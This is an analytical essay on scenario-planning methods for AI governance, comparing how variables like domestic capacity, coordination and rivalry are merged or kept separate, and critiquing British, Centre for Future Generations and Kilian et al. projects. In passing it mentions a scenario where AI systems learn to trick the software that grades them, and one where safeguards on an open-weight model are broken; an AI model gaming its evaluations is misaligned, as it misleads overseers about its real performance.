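Their review also warns about the middle of a scale. Scenario planners once commonly offered a best case, a worst case and something in between, and clients almost always chose the middle. On the merged governance axis, the middle score covers seven combinations, so a client who chose it still wouldn't know whether to prepare for capable rivals or powerless friends.

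### When merging is harmless

Merging the variables loses no information if the combinations that remain after consistency checks form a chain, where each step from one combination to the next improves at least one variable and worsens none. Each combination then has its own score, so the score determines the values of all three variables.

A chain also makes the choice of weights less important, because any positive weights put its combinations in the same order. If the combinations don't form a chain, there is at least one pair in which each is better on some variable, like the capable rivals and the powerless friends. Depending on the weights, either one can rank higher or the two can tie.

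The full governance box is far from a chain. Each step in a chain must raise the total by at least one point, so a chain can hold at most seven of the 27 combinations, and a group would have to rule out at least 20 to get one. The two illustrative exclusions used earlier left 22. Even the workshop with six exclusions kept 15, and three of those share a total of 4, so at most one of them could be in a chain.

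Cross-impact scoring gives merging more support. In the simplified example with two values per variable, if rivalry weakens capacity, the only two consistent combinations are the two ends of a merged axis. If experts enter 0 for the disputed effect of rivalry on capacity, three combinations survive:

- weak capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry
- strong capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry
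- strong capacity, binding coordination, managed rivalry

These three form a chain, so an axis with three marked points would keep all of them. A two-by-two matrix marks only the ends of each axis, so it would drop the middle one. The result also depends on illustrative scores, and a planner who cares about transitional worlds would need combinations outside the chain.

Merging can also be harmless when the surviving combinations do not form a chain, if the same decision is best for every combination with the same score. For example, an emergency agency might be deciding whether hospitals should practise working without AI systems to prepare for a major failure. The hospitals need the same drills whether the failure is caused by weak regulators or by a race between great powers, so the agency can put both causes into one bad scenario.

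Convergence Analysis describes a similar case with a single scale. In its published views on safety, Anthropic considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic answers to how hard it is to make AI safe. Its two research aims, making systems safer and finding better ways to measure their safety, are useful in all three cases. Convergence Analysis thinks a small number of scenarios may be enough to plan for one organisation or assess one area of policy, while broader questions will probably need more variables.

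A government's choice between a regulator and treaty verification does not meet this condition, because the best option differs between two worlds with the same score. Most decisions about how to govern AI probably don't meet it either, because different policies act on different variables. A group can check its own case by looking for two combinations with the same score that would lead it to choose differently. If an honest search finds none, the group can merge the variables.

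Keeping the variables separate helps only if the group also considers them together. Convergence Analysis warns that judging parameters one at a time can hide effects that appear only in combination. For instance, someone who generally prefers AI to advance slowly might prefer faster progress if AI turned out to be easy to make safe. Similarly, intense rivalry makes verification more valuable if states have a treaty or a realistic prospect of one, but otherwise there may be nothing to verify.

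### Merging only part of the way

A group that needs a small scenario set can merge two of the variables and keep the third. Two variables with three values each give totals from 2 to 6. Crossing those five totals with the three values of the remaining variable gives 15 positions for the 27 combinations. The chance of guessing the combination from its position rises from 26% to 56%, though the choice of which two to merge matters a lot:

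| Merged pair | Separate variable | Capable rivals | Powerless friends | Can the group tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination and rivalry | Capacity | 3, strong | 5, weak | Yes |
| Capacity and coordination | Rivalry | 5, intense | 3, low | Yes |
| Capacity and rivalry | Coordination | 4, limited | 4, limited | No |

Merging capacity with rivalry is the worst option here because it hides the difference that determines the choice between the regulator and verification. It also requires assuming an answer to the disputed question of whether rivalry weakens or strengthens capacity. Coordination and rivalry are the safest pair to merge, because there is much less dispute that rivalry makes agreements harder. The British government's "global cooperation" scale merges these two.

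Crossing capacity with a merged "international relations" axis gives four scenarios, with strong or weak governments in either a cooperative or a hostile world. They cover four of the eight combinations in the simplified box, including all three in the chain above. The merger excludes worlds where hostile powers have a binding treaty, as in the Cold War, and worlds where friendly powers have none. Losing the technology axis is a bigger drawback, because the writers must hold technology constant or vary it within the stories.

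If technology has to keep its own axis, the group can choose better ends for the political axis. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* cautions that yes-or-no ends easily produce good, bad and status quo scenarios, and so does "strong to weak governance". The book recommends making the ends qualitatively different and describing each with three or four short points instead of a single word. An axis could run from capable rivals to powerless friends. Each end would then have some advantage, and every discussion would raise the choice between the regulator and verification. This leaves out the worlds where everything goes well or everything goes badly, but those are probably the easiest to imagine without a workshop.

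A group could also use one governance variable as the axis and vary the other two inside the scenarios. Scenario planners have used narrow axes since at least 1968, when Pierre Wack drew his first matrix for Shell's French company. It crossed the availability of natural gas with whether France would liberalise its oil regime. In the standard procedure that Roth and colleagues outline, the group adds details to each quadrant after choosing the axes. A group that put capacity on the axis could specify coordination and rivalry at this step, for example by writing one version of a strong-capacity scenario with a treaty and another without.

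Writers may fill in whichever values usually go together. They then pair strong domestic capacity with a treaty and friendly powers, and so merge the variables without deciding to. Stating all three values at the top of each scenario makes this easy to spot. The axis should be the variable that matters most for the decision. In the regulator example, this is domestic capacity, because a government that can already halt any release gains little from more inspectors, whatever its relations with other states.

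## Can three separate variables still yield only four or five scenarios?

Yes, because the number of variables does not determine how many scenarios a group writes. In 2017, Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, a network of agencies that keeps vital production and infrastructure running in a crisis, developed scenarios for 2030. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) describes how the project team defined ten variables with four values each, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Software kept the 10,000 most consistent, and the organisation wrote five scenarios.

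The extra work is deciding which combinations to write up. The governance box is small enough for a group to do this by hand.

### Four scenarios that contain every pair

If each variable is limited to its extremes (weak or strong capacity, no coordination or binding coordination, and low or intense rivalry), the three variables form eight combinations. They also form 12 pairs of values, four for each pair of variables. Each scenario contains three of these pairs, so at least four scenarios are needed to cover all 12. The four below contain each pair once.

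| Domestic capacity | Coordination | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | Intense |
| Weak | Binding | Low |
| Strong | None | Low |
| Strong | Binding | Intense |

Statisticians call this a half-fraction design because it uses half of the combinations. Strong capacity appears once with a treaty and once without, and the same balance holds for every other pair of variables. The correlation between any two variables in the set is therefore zero.

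To build such a set, a group can start from any combination and add three more, each keeping a different one of its values and reversing the other two. Starting from strong capacity, binding coordination and low rivalry gives the four combinations missing from the table, which also contain every pair of values once. Neither set includes both the best world and the worst, because two scenarios in the same set always share one value. A group that wants both can add whichever is missing as a fifth scenario.

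Engineers face the same problem when they test a system with on-off switches. Most faults come from interactions among a few components, so a set of tests that includes every pair of settings is a good start. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tests are enough for three switches, five for four switches and six for as many as ten. A group that adds technology as a fourth variable with two values therefore needs only one more scenario. It can start from any combination and add four others, each keeping a different one of the original values and reversing the other three.

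Nobody has shown that policies fail the way software does, and a plan that fails only when three conditions coincide could pass all four scenarios. The half-fraction also creates patterns that readers could mistake for claims about politics. In the table, for example, strong capacity with binding coordination always comes with intense rivalry.

The half in the table has the advantage of leaving out weak capacity with binding coordination and intense rivalry, the only combination that looked doubtful earlier. But it also leaves out strong capacity with no coordination and intense rivalry, which a change in domestic law alone could bring about.

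### How an exclusion changes the number

Suppose the group rules out combining weak capacity with binding coordination. The evidence discussed earlier justifies only a warning on this pair, but a cautious group might exclude it. Six combinations and 11 pairs remain.

Although there is one pair fewer to cover, the group now needs five scenarios. Weak capacity has to appear twice, once with each level of rivalry, and so does binding coordination. No scenario can contain both, so this takes four scenarios. None of the four has strong capacity without coordination, which requires a fifth:

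| Domestic capacity | Coordination | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | Low |
| Weak | None | Intense |
| Strong | Binding | Low |
| Strong | Binding | Intense |
| Strong | None | Intense |

The last scenario could have low rivalry instead.

A group that stopped after the first four scenarios would cover ten of the 11 pairs, but capacity would be strong in exactly the scenarios with a treaty. Capacity and coordination would therefore vary together again, and the result would be a two-by-two matrix that crosses rivalry with a merged governance axis.

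Four other sets of four scenarios also cover ten pairs. In each of them, either weak capacity or binding coordination appears with only one level of rivalry. If the group can't write a fifth scenario, the pair to give up is probably binding coordination with intense rivalry, which already carries a warning. The group would then write these four:

- weak capacity, no coordination, low rivalry
- weak capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry
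- strong capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry
- strong capacity, binding coordination, low rivalry

If the group also formally excludes binding coordination with intense rivalry, these four cover all ten remaining pairs, so the minimum, which had risen from four to five, returns to four. Serra and colleagues report a similar reversal in an example with five switches, where the minimum is six tests with zero or one forbidden pairs, five with two, and six again with three. A group should therefore recalculate the minimum whenever it changes its exclusions.

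### Bringing back the middle values

In the full governance box, any two variables have nine possible pairs of values, and each scenario contains only one of them. Covering every pair would take at least nine scenarios. Five scenarios can contain at most 15 of the 27 pairs across the three variables.

A group can reach that maximum by adding a fifth scenario, which combines partial capacity, limited coordination and managed rivalry, to the half-fraction in the first table. The set then includes every value of every variable. The fifth scenario is also fairly close to the present, which suits participants who want a business-as-usual scenario, though readers may treat it as the forecast.

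Covering every value is much easier than covering every pair, but it gives little protection against merging. Experts in the Finnish project rated how well each pair of values fitted together, from −3 to 3, and the software averaged these ratings for each combination. Seeve and Vilkkumaa then propose finding the smallest set of combinations that includes every value at least once. If several sets tie for smallest, they prefer the one whose least consistent combination has the highest average rating.

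For the governance box, the smallest such set has three scenarios. If experts give the highest ratings to values that usually occur together, the method selects these:

- weak capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry
- partial capacity, limited coordination, managed rivalry
- strong capacity, binding coordination, low rivalry

This is the merged axis with three points marked on it. A group working with correlated variables should therefore also count the pairs its scenarios cover.

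### Selecting from a large solution space

With more variables, a group may have hundreds of combinations left, too many to compare. It can look for the scenarios that differ most from each other, sort the combinations into clusters, let experts vote, or start from the decision it has to make.

One way to choose a small set is to pick scenarios that differ as much as possible. *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) introduced a distance measure for whole sets of scenarios and a short algorithm for selecting them. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) wanted to avoid sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and sets that arbitrarily combine a few extreme scenarios with cautious ones. They applied their method to the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on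 Climate Change's emissions scenarios and found that a more diverse set was possible. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) examined six major sets and found relatively good diversity, but also a trade-off between covering more possibilities and avoiding redundant scenarios.

The result depends on how the group measures difference. One simple measure counts the variables on which two scenarios differ and adds up the counts for every pair. The half-fraction scores 12, and so does a matrix that crosses capacity with a merged axis for coordination and rivalry, even though two of the matrix's variables always move together. The group can distinguish the two sets by comparing the two most similar scenarios in each, which differ on two variables in the half-fraction and on only one in the matrix.

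Choosing the scenarios that differ most tends to exclude moderate ones. If the distance from weak to strong capacity counts as twice the distance from weak to partial, the four most different scenarios in the full governance box use only extreme values, so none has partial capacity, which the host states probably have today. Seeve and Vilkkumaa also object that distance methods can leave out values that participants considered important.

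Participants may also disagree about what counts as a big difference. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) presents a method designed to be robust to such disagreements. The agricultural research partnership CGIAR has used the method for regional scenarios on food security and the environment.

Another approach needs more care when variables are correlated. *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* selects scenarios along principal components, the directions in which the uncertainties vary most. If capacity, coordination and rivalry are strongly correlated, the first component is close to the merged axis. Scenarios along the other components then separate capable rivals from powerless friends, so a group that has to limit its scenarios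 shouldn't cut these first.

**Clustering.** A group can also sort similar combinations into classes and write one scenario for each. Johansen prefers this to picking four scenarios, because the classes together still cover the whole solution space. Norwegian defence planners use the classes to identify the tasks the armed forces must be able to perform, and write specific cases within a class to work out how much capability each task requires.

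Clustering hides differences within a class, and a typical member is a poor guide to the unusual ones. It also works best when there are gaps between groups of combinations, and the full governance box has none. Its 27 combinations form a regular grid, so any boundary is a matter of choice. The 15 combinations that remain after the workshop's six doubtful exclusions fall into two overlapping blocks, which a clustering program would probably return as "weak governance" and "strong governance".

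**Expert voting** is quick, and participants may care more about scenarios they chose themselves. But people usually vote for individual scenarios, while the group needs a good set. If most participants worry about intense rivalry, all four winners from the eight extreme combinations could contain it. Those four would cover only eight of the 12 pairs, and none would include the friendlier relations that a minority expected. Voting between complete sets, such as the two half-fractions, avoids this.

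People can also correct a formula's result. In the Finnish project, four scenarios could have covered all 40 values, but the client wanted five, including certain combinations of values that the consistency filter might have removed. The team therefore picked the final set by hand.

*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) describes how to choose scenarios that expose weaknesses in a proposed policy and also differ from each other. For a choice between funding a domestic AI regulator and funding treaty verification, a useful set needs at least one scenario that clearly favours the regulator and at least one that clearly favours verification.

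The half-fraction in the first table has both worlds, each with binding coordination. The scenario with strong capacity and intense rivalry resembles the world of capable rivals, where verification is worth more, while the one with weak capacity and low rivalry resembles the world of powerless friends, where the regulator is worth more. The corresponding scenarios in the other half have no treaty to verify, so the comparison is less useful there.

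Selecting scenarios by relevance tends to drop worlds in which every option does well, and the set may help little once the government faces a different decision. Requiring diversity as well partly protects against this.

### Showing the scenarios on a two-axis chart

A group can still present its scenarios in the familiar two-by-two format. Because the half-fraction contains every pair once, any two of its variables can serve as axes, and each quadrant will hold exactly one scenario. The value of the third variable goes inside the quadrant:

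| | Low rivalry | Intense rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong capacity** | No coordination | Binding coordination |
| **Weak capacity** | Binding coordination | No coordination |

The chart looks like an ordinary matrix, but the group chose the scenarios before the axes. The caption has to explain this, or readers may think that strong capacity and intense rivalry lead to a treaty. It should also mention any combinations the group excluded as impossible. Two of the five scenarios that follow from ruling out weak capacity with binding coordination fall in the quadrant for strong capacity and intense rivalry. One has a treaty and the other does not, but a chart that marked only their positions would show them as one.

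When there are many variables, software can calculate the axes. The Finnish team used multiple correspondence analysis, which places combinations on a plane so that those with few values in common tend to lie far apart. Seeve and Vilkkumaa report that the horizontal axis captured 21.88% of the variation among the 10,000 combinations and the vertical axis 8.86%, so the chart left out more than two thirds of it. The chart showed the distances between the first four scenarios well but hid most of the difference between the third and the fifth. In the interactive version, users can click a point to see all its values. A printed chart needs a table of those values beside it, and its caption should give the share of variation shown and name any scenarios that are less alike than they look.

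Calculated axes mix several variables and have no natural names. If an editor labels one of them "strength of governance", readers will take it for the merged axis the group was trying to avoid.

The matrix above could have this caption: "Coordination is a third variable. We chose its value in each quadrant so that the four scenarios include every pair of values once. Each quadrant could also occur with the opposite coordination value, but we have not written scenarios for those four combinations."

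## How have AI scenario projects used morphological analysis?

Three AI scenario projects have described their use of morphological analysis in enough detail to compare. The British government published the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* in 2024 and an update in 2026. The Centre for Future Generations published its scenarios in 2025. The oldest project, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), is a survey study that combined expert ratings of possible AI futures.

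None of the three projects gave domestic capacity its own variable. Each put state control over AI companies inside another variable, and the British team also merged coordination and rivalry into one variable.

| | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations | Kilian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 5 with two ends each (6 in 2026) | 9, each yes or no | 14 with three or four values each |
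| Combinations | 32 | 512 | 15,116,544 |
| Coordination and rivalry | One axis | Separate | Separate |
| State control of developers | Inside "distribution and model access" (2026) | Inside the definition of rivalry | Inside "race dynamics" |
| Consistency judgements | Experts tested every outcome against every other | The team judged pairs and triplets | Nobody judged pairs |
| Combinations left | 13 | Not reported; 210 under the published rules | Not reported |
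| Published reasons | General associations, no list of exclusions | Four exclusions with reasons | None for particular pairs |

### The British scenarios of 2023

The British team worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The report is dated January 2024, and the government released it in April 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed.

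The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. Each became an axis with two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team admitted that two outcomes per axis was unrealistic and planned to restore the detail when it wrote the stories.

Clustering affected the governance variables more than any later step. The original 27 variables included "international cooperation on AI" and "level of conflict in the world" as separate items, which are fairly close to coordination and rivalry. The team put both into the geopolitics axis, along with supply chains and cooperation on other issues such as climate change. That axis runs from diverging regulations and more conflict at the low end to aligned regulations and less conflict at the high end. Because the two variables were merged before the morphological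 analysis began, no combination of the five axes could describe rivals who fight over technology but share rules for AI.

Experts then tested each outcome against every other, a total of 40 pairs. This removed 19 of the 32 combinations, and the experts voted to choose the final five from the remaining 13.

The methodology chapter doesn't list the 19 rejected combinations or the pairs that ruled them out. Four pairs could have been enough. For example, if one end of each axis is troublesome and is inconsistent with the troublesome end of the next axis in the list, the four resulting X marks would leave exactly 13 combinations. The experts may have relied on quite different pairs, but readers can't check, and in a box this small one mistaken X removes eight combinations.

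The report does say which outcomes the experts found "most strongly coherent" with each other. The experts matched low cooperation with unsafe systems and high capability, and high cooperation with controlled access, safe systems and heavy use. These are correlations, and some of the reasons given are tentative. For example, low cooperation and poor safety are matched because both exist today and could plausibly be related. That would be a poor argument for an X, though nothing in the chapter shows that anyone used it as one.

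### What changed in the 2026 update

The update from GO-Science has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. It describes how the 2023 team narrowed 32 combinations to five scenarios but gives no such figures for its own uncertainties, which would form 64 combinations if each had two possible values. Four of its five scenarios are developed from the earlier set. The team added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. The update therefore looks more like a revision of the existing scenarios than a second morphological analysis.

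| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores show why it was useful to separate labour displacement from adoption. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, but they score 2 and 5 for displacement. In Augmented Growth, people keep working alongside AI and unemployment is stable, while in Take-Off, unemployment rises above recession levels. An employment ministry would care about that difference more than any other in the set, and a combined axis could have hidden it. Someone might have merged the two variables because their correlation across the five scenarios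 is 0.73.

The team made the opposite decision about constraints such as shortages of computing power, which it merged into capability. But shortages can also limit the use of AI that is already very capable. In Augmented Growth, demand exceeds what power grids and data centres can supply, and organisations have to ration their use of AI. In Transformation Economy, larger supplies of energy and computing power have made AI much cheaper to run. Both scenarios score 3 for capability, so the score doesn't reflect this difference. The shortage is one of the reasons that workers keep their jobs in Augmented Growth, so it probably warranted a separate scale as much as labour displacement did.

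### One score for cooperation and rivalry

The high end of the 2023 geopolitics axis described less conflict, but its 2026 replacement, "global cooperation", includes competition at both ends. That may be realistic for 2030, but no score on the new axis describes low rivalry, so the team now treats continued competition as a fixed assumption instead of a variable.

It is also hard to tell what a given score measures. Slow Burn gets a 3, although its section on cooperation mentions no agreements. States restrict trade in AI inputs and launch frequent cyberattacks, and the score seems to be middling because good defences prevent escalation. The 3 therefore reflects moderate rivalry much more than coordination.

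Transformation Economy and Take-Off both score 1. In Take-Off, an AI arms race is as tense as the Cold War, and states take reckless risks to avoid falling behind for good. In Transformation Economy, countries like the United Kingdom depend on foreign technology and may lose access to it if they fall out with the supplier. A foreign ministry would prepare for these two scenarios very differently.

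Augmented Growth gets its 5 because allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, share safety standards for the most capable systems. But compliance with international baselines is partial, and governments suspect each other of cheating. By the definitions used here, this is limited coordination at best, since nothing suggests that China and the United States have bound themselves to the same rules. None of the five British scenarios has binding coordination.

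The team argues that high AI security would require cooperation on standards, because development is global and no country can guarantee security alone. It rightly treats this link as a tendency that a scenario may break, not as a reason to exclude high security with low cooperation. The Transformation Economy scenario, for example, scores 4 for security and 1 for cooperation.

They were more cautious about capability. According to the report's notes on how the uncertainties interact, very capable AI could drive an arms race or push countries to cooperate. Only the arms race appears in the scenarios, because the one scenario with a capability score above 3 has the lowest possible score for cooperation. None of the scenarios would help an official who wants to know how an international agreement would cope with runaway AI progress.

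### Where the British scenarios put state control

Government control over AI companies appears in the stories under "distribution and model access". The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios contain almost the same sentence, in which the American government uses various policy levers to control the leading companies without owning them. Cooperation scores 5 in one scenario and 1 in the other, so the writers evidently thought that domestic control was compatible with either level of cooperation.

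In Take-Off, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership that decides who may use the most advanced systems, and China has nationalised its AI sector. This comes close to combining strong capacity with intense rivalry, a pair that a cautious workshop might have ruled out. None of the scales records this combination. The three scenarios' distribution scores of 3, 1 and 2 do not measure the state's power over developers, and nothing prompted the writers to consider how Augmented Growth would turn out if the US government lacked that power.

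Both editions leave out any new intervention by the British government so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. This exclusion is sensible, because a scenario that already contains a policy can't show what difference the policy makes. But the need to test policies doesn't explain why neither edition has a variable for American and Chinese capacity, which is as much an external condition for Britain as the pace of technical progress.

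An annex to the update also assumes that, in every scenario, regulation, major redistribution and public backlash have not stopped the course of events. GO-Science published the update on 15 June 2026, three days after the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. None of the scenarios includes a host government that regularly forces companies to withdraw their models.

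Users can adapt the scenarios, as the Department of Health and Social Care has done. It treated high capability as a certainty, kept the three scenarios that fitted this assumption, and extended each further into the future. It also reinterpreted "global cooperation" as whether the United Kingdom builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards. That is a reasonable question for a health department, but it differs from whether states have bound themselves to common rules or are trying to obstruct each other. The change was easy to make because the axis already covered several things.

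### Nine yes-or-no parameters

The Centre for Future Generations wanted more than two dimensions and based its approach partly on Norwegian defence planning. It began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI (its tables list only 22) and cut them to nine. It kept only parameters in the middle of the causal chain. It considered public backlash too far upstream, because backlash matters mainly by making a halt to AI development or a treaty more likely. Job losses were too far downstream, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

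The team used this filter to make the parameters as causally independent as possible. It could easily have cost them either rivalry or coordination, since each affects the other, but they kept both:

- **Escalating rivalry** means that the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to beat the other to a decisive strategic advantage. Investments above $10 billion, nationalisation and far-reaching partnerships with companies all count.
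- **A multilateral agreement** means that at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have adopted a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold.

Applying the filter involved a lot of judgement. For example, "guardrails against misuse" was kept partly because misuse could affect the chances of an arms race or a treaty, and public backlash was dropped for much the same reason.

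None of the 22 listed parameters measures whether governments can regulate developers. The closest is rivalry, whose definition includes nationalisation, which gives a state control over its AI companies. If a government nationalised them to win a race, that would help switch the rivalry parameter to "yes", but nationalising them for safety reasons would not change any of the nine parameters. The definition therefore ties strong state control to intense rivalry, which is one side of the unresolved argument about how rivalry affects capacity.

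Yes-or-no values also can't represent intermediate outcomes. For example, a binding treaty among 19 countries counts as no agreement, and a chip war without giant state projects counts as no escalation.

### Checking the published exclusions

Nine parameters with two values each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of values and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. In cross-consistency assessment, only inconsistency justifies an X. The centre published four exclusions, each with a reason and a code of ones and zeros.

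| Excluded values, as coded | Reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment method | Alignment matters less if AI can't accelerate its own development | Keeps only the futures in which alignment is solved |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead over China, no multilateral agreement | These can't all hold while companies lead development | The explanation and the definition give opposite meanings of "narrow" |
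| Powerful open-weight models, insufficient guardrails | The team wanted to concentrate on misuse | Removes the futures with misuse |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated AI research | AI would probably not become a security priority without self-accelerating progress | The code fits the reason, but the reason is doubtful |

The code for open-weight models appears to be reversed. According to the explanation, the team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It didn't consider these futures unlikely, only less useful for policy. But the code excludes open-weight models with failing guardrails, which are the futures the team meant to keep. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes one such future among its published endings, in which a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely downloadable model, uncensored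 versions spread online, and hackers use them to overwhelm companies and local governments. The definition of guardrails also covers only closed models and biological design tools so, read literally, it doesn't measure the misuse of open-weight models.

The alignment code has a similar problem. A scalable alignment method would keep AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work. The team reasons that this matters less if AI research isn't automated. That would justify ignoring the parameter in slower futures, but the code instead requires somebody to have found such a method in all of them. The centre's own Plateau scenario doesn't fit this rule, because AI progress stalls in it, yet AI systems still learn to trick the software that grades them.

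The exclusion with three values is sound by the definitions. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of all competitors, and a narrow American lead over China is less than a year, so an American front-runner can't meet both definitions. The exceptions would be a Chinese front-runner or an international consortium, and a consortium would presumably need an agreement. But the explanation describes the narrow lead as at least one year. On that reading the values don't contradict each other, and the exclusion would remove the ordinary future in which one American company is a year ahead of everybody.

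The centre doesn't say whether these four exclusions are the only ones. If they are, 210 of the 512 combinations (41%) remain, almost the same share as in the British project. Reversing the codes for open-weight models and alignment would still leave 210 combinations, but 98 of them would be different, so anyone who rebuilt the box from the published codes could get nearly half of the remaining combinations wrong.

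These slips are visible only because the centre published its codes. The British exclusions may contain worse ones.

### Would governments race without automated AI research?

The exclusion of escalating rivalry without automated AI research needs closer examination because it concerns a governance variable and can be tested against events. The centre counts AI research as automated once AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster.

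Its reason was that AI would probably not become a national security priority before then, but it already had. In 2023 the United States cited national security when it announced limits on American investment in Chinese AI and advanced chips, as the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) noted at the time. AI systems were then nowhere near tripling the speed of research. Three years later GO-Science wrote that nations across the world increasingly treat AI as a national security imperative, and in November 2026 the United States was still tightening its chip restrictions. Governments that expect AI to accelerate its own development have a reason to start racing before it can.

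The exclusion may still hold under the centre's strict definition, which requires giant state projects on both sides. China arguably qualifies, because GO-Science calls its leading developers "effectively public-private partnerships". The United States fits the definition less well, because private companies lead development there and the government's most dramatic intervention of 2026 held one of them back.

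In any case, late 2026 may not be an example of rivalry without automated research. By June the leading developers were already using AI to speed up important parts of their research, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the overall speedup has reached a factor of three, which would rule the example out. The restrictions of 2023 are clearer evidence. They don't meet the centre's definition of escalation, but they show one power working to obstruct the other's AI programme, which is half of what "intense" rivalry means here. This pair should have a K.

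The exclusion affects the stories. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, talk of an arms race fades once officials decide that AI won't give them a decisive military edge, even though the trade war continues. In Big AI, a scenario in which a few American companies dominate, Beijing invests heavily but stops short of a full race for much the same reason. The set therefore leaves out a future in which both governments spend heavily on a race towards a breakthrough that never comes, although governments have made similar expensive mistakes before.

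### From 512 combinations to two variables

After the pruning, the team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten narratives. It didn't write a separate scenario when changing a parameter made no real difference to a narrative. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts, and their comments led to some of the final distinctions. For instance, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but then added a second ending in which the powers settle into a long standoff.

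The published set has five scenarios, each with two endings, arranged on a chart by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. At least two of the scenarios share a quadrant. The chart doesn't show rivalry or coordination, so readers have to infer them from titles such as Diplomacy and Arms Race.

The morphological box allows a world to have both coordination and rivalry, although those titles suggest that it gets one or the other. Under the four published exclusions, 84 of the 210 combinations have escalating rivalry, and 48 of those 84 also have a multilateral agreement. But when the team described a typical case of escalation, it specified that no treaty exists. The ending called Unstable Pause, in which cooperation on safety breaks down into great-power rivalry, comes nearest to having both. So the project kept coordination and rivalry separate through every formal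 step, but largely treated them as alternatives when it grouped and named its scenarios.

Diplomacy does fill the gap in the British set, since it combines AI that accelerates its own development with international cooperation.

### Why averaged ratings don't test consistency

Kilian and colleagues built by far the largest morphological box. Its 14 variables include race dynamics, international governance, corporate governance and technical matters such as the speed of AI progress, and their values can be combined in 15,116,544 ways. Their survey is now mainly of historical interest, since its respondents thought that AI able to do most human cognitive tasks was more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than in under 20.

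The governance variables are not fully separate. Corporate governance covers whether companies agree on safety standards among themselves, so it doesn't measure domestic capacity. State power appears under race dynamics, whose four values are cooperation, isolation, monopolisation and arms race. Under monopolisation, companies may grow beyond the reach of governments. In an arms race, governments take control of research and use the companies as part of their military power. A combination can contain only one of these values, so the box can't represent an arms race between governments that can't control their own companies. This mix of weak capacity and intense rivalry is one of the two bad worlds in the cross-impact example.

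The researchers received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents rated each value by itself and were instructed to treat the values independently. A computer then averaged the ratings for every pair of values. The researchers describe this step as part of cross-consistency assessment, but they didn't ask anyone whether two values could coexist. The only pairs they describe removing are duplicates, such as a value paired with itself.

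The published ratings show what goes wrong:

| International governance | Race dynamics | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.43) | Cooperation (0.37) | 0.400 |
| Strong (0.43) | Arms race (0.67) | 0.550 |
| Weak (0.44) | Cooperation (0.37) | 0.405 |
| Weak (0.44) | Arms race (0.67) | 0.555 |

Strong international governance gets a higher score with an arms race than with cooperation because respondents thought an arms race more likely. An arms race raises the average by 0.15 whatever it is paired with. Respondents rated each value separately, so the averages can't show how two values fit together.

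The ratings can't serve as joint probabilities either. Two things can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so if the ratings were probabilities, strong governance and an arms race could occur together at most 43% of the time, but the average rating for that pair is 55%. The ratings for the four race dynamics also add up to 2.16, while the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

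Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the ratings, but these do not measure whether two values are compatible. Two ratings may rise and fall together because some respondents are more worried than others, or because the two values would be about equally disruptive. The study reports a strong negative correlation between a fast takeoff and a timeline of more than 40 years, yet the two are compatible under its definitions. A fast takeoff means that AI goes from human level to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, which could happen in 2070 as well as in 2030.

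Some of the counts conflict. The text mentions 47 values, but the appendix defines 46, which is also the number that yields 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers report using 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 values allow only 981 pairs from different variables. These discrepancies don't change the main problem, but they make the pruning impossible to reconstruct.

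The researchers formed scenarios by using an algorithm to group pairs with similar scores, then assigning values to four groups that run roughly from low impact to high. A separate network analysis of the correlations found two communities of values, which are the two ends of a merged governance axis. One includes an arms race, weak international governance and declining safety coordination between companies, all rated 0.73 or more for impact. The other includes cooperation, strong international governance and ideal corporate standards, all rated 0.15 or less.

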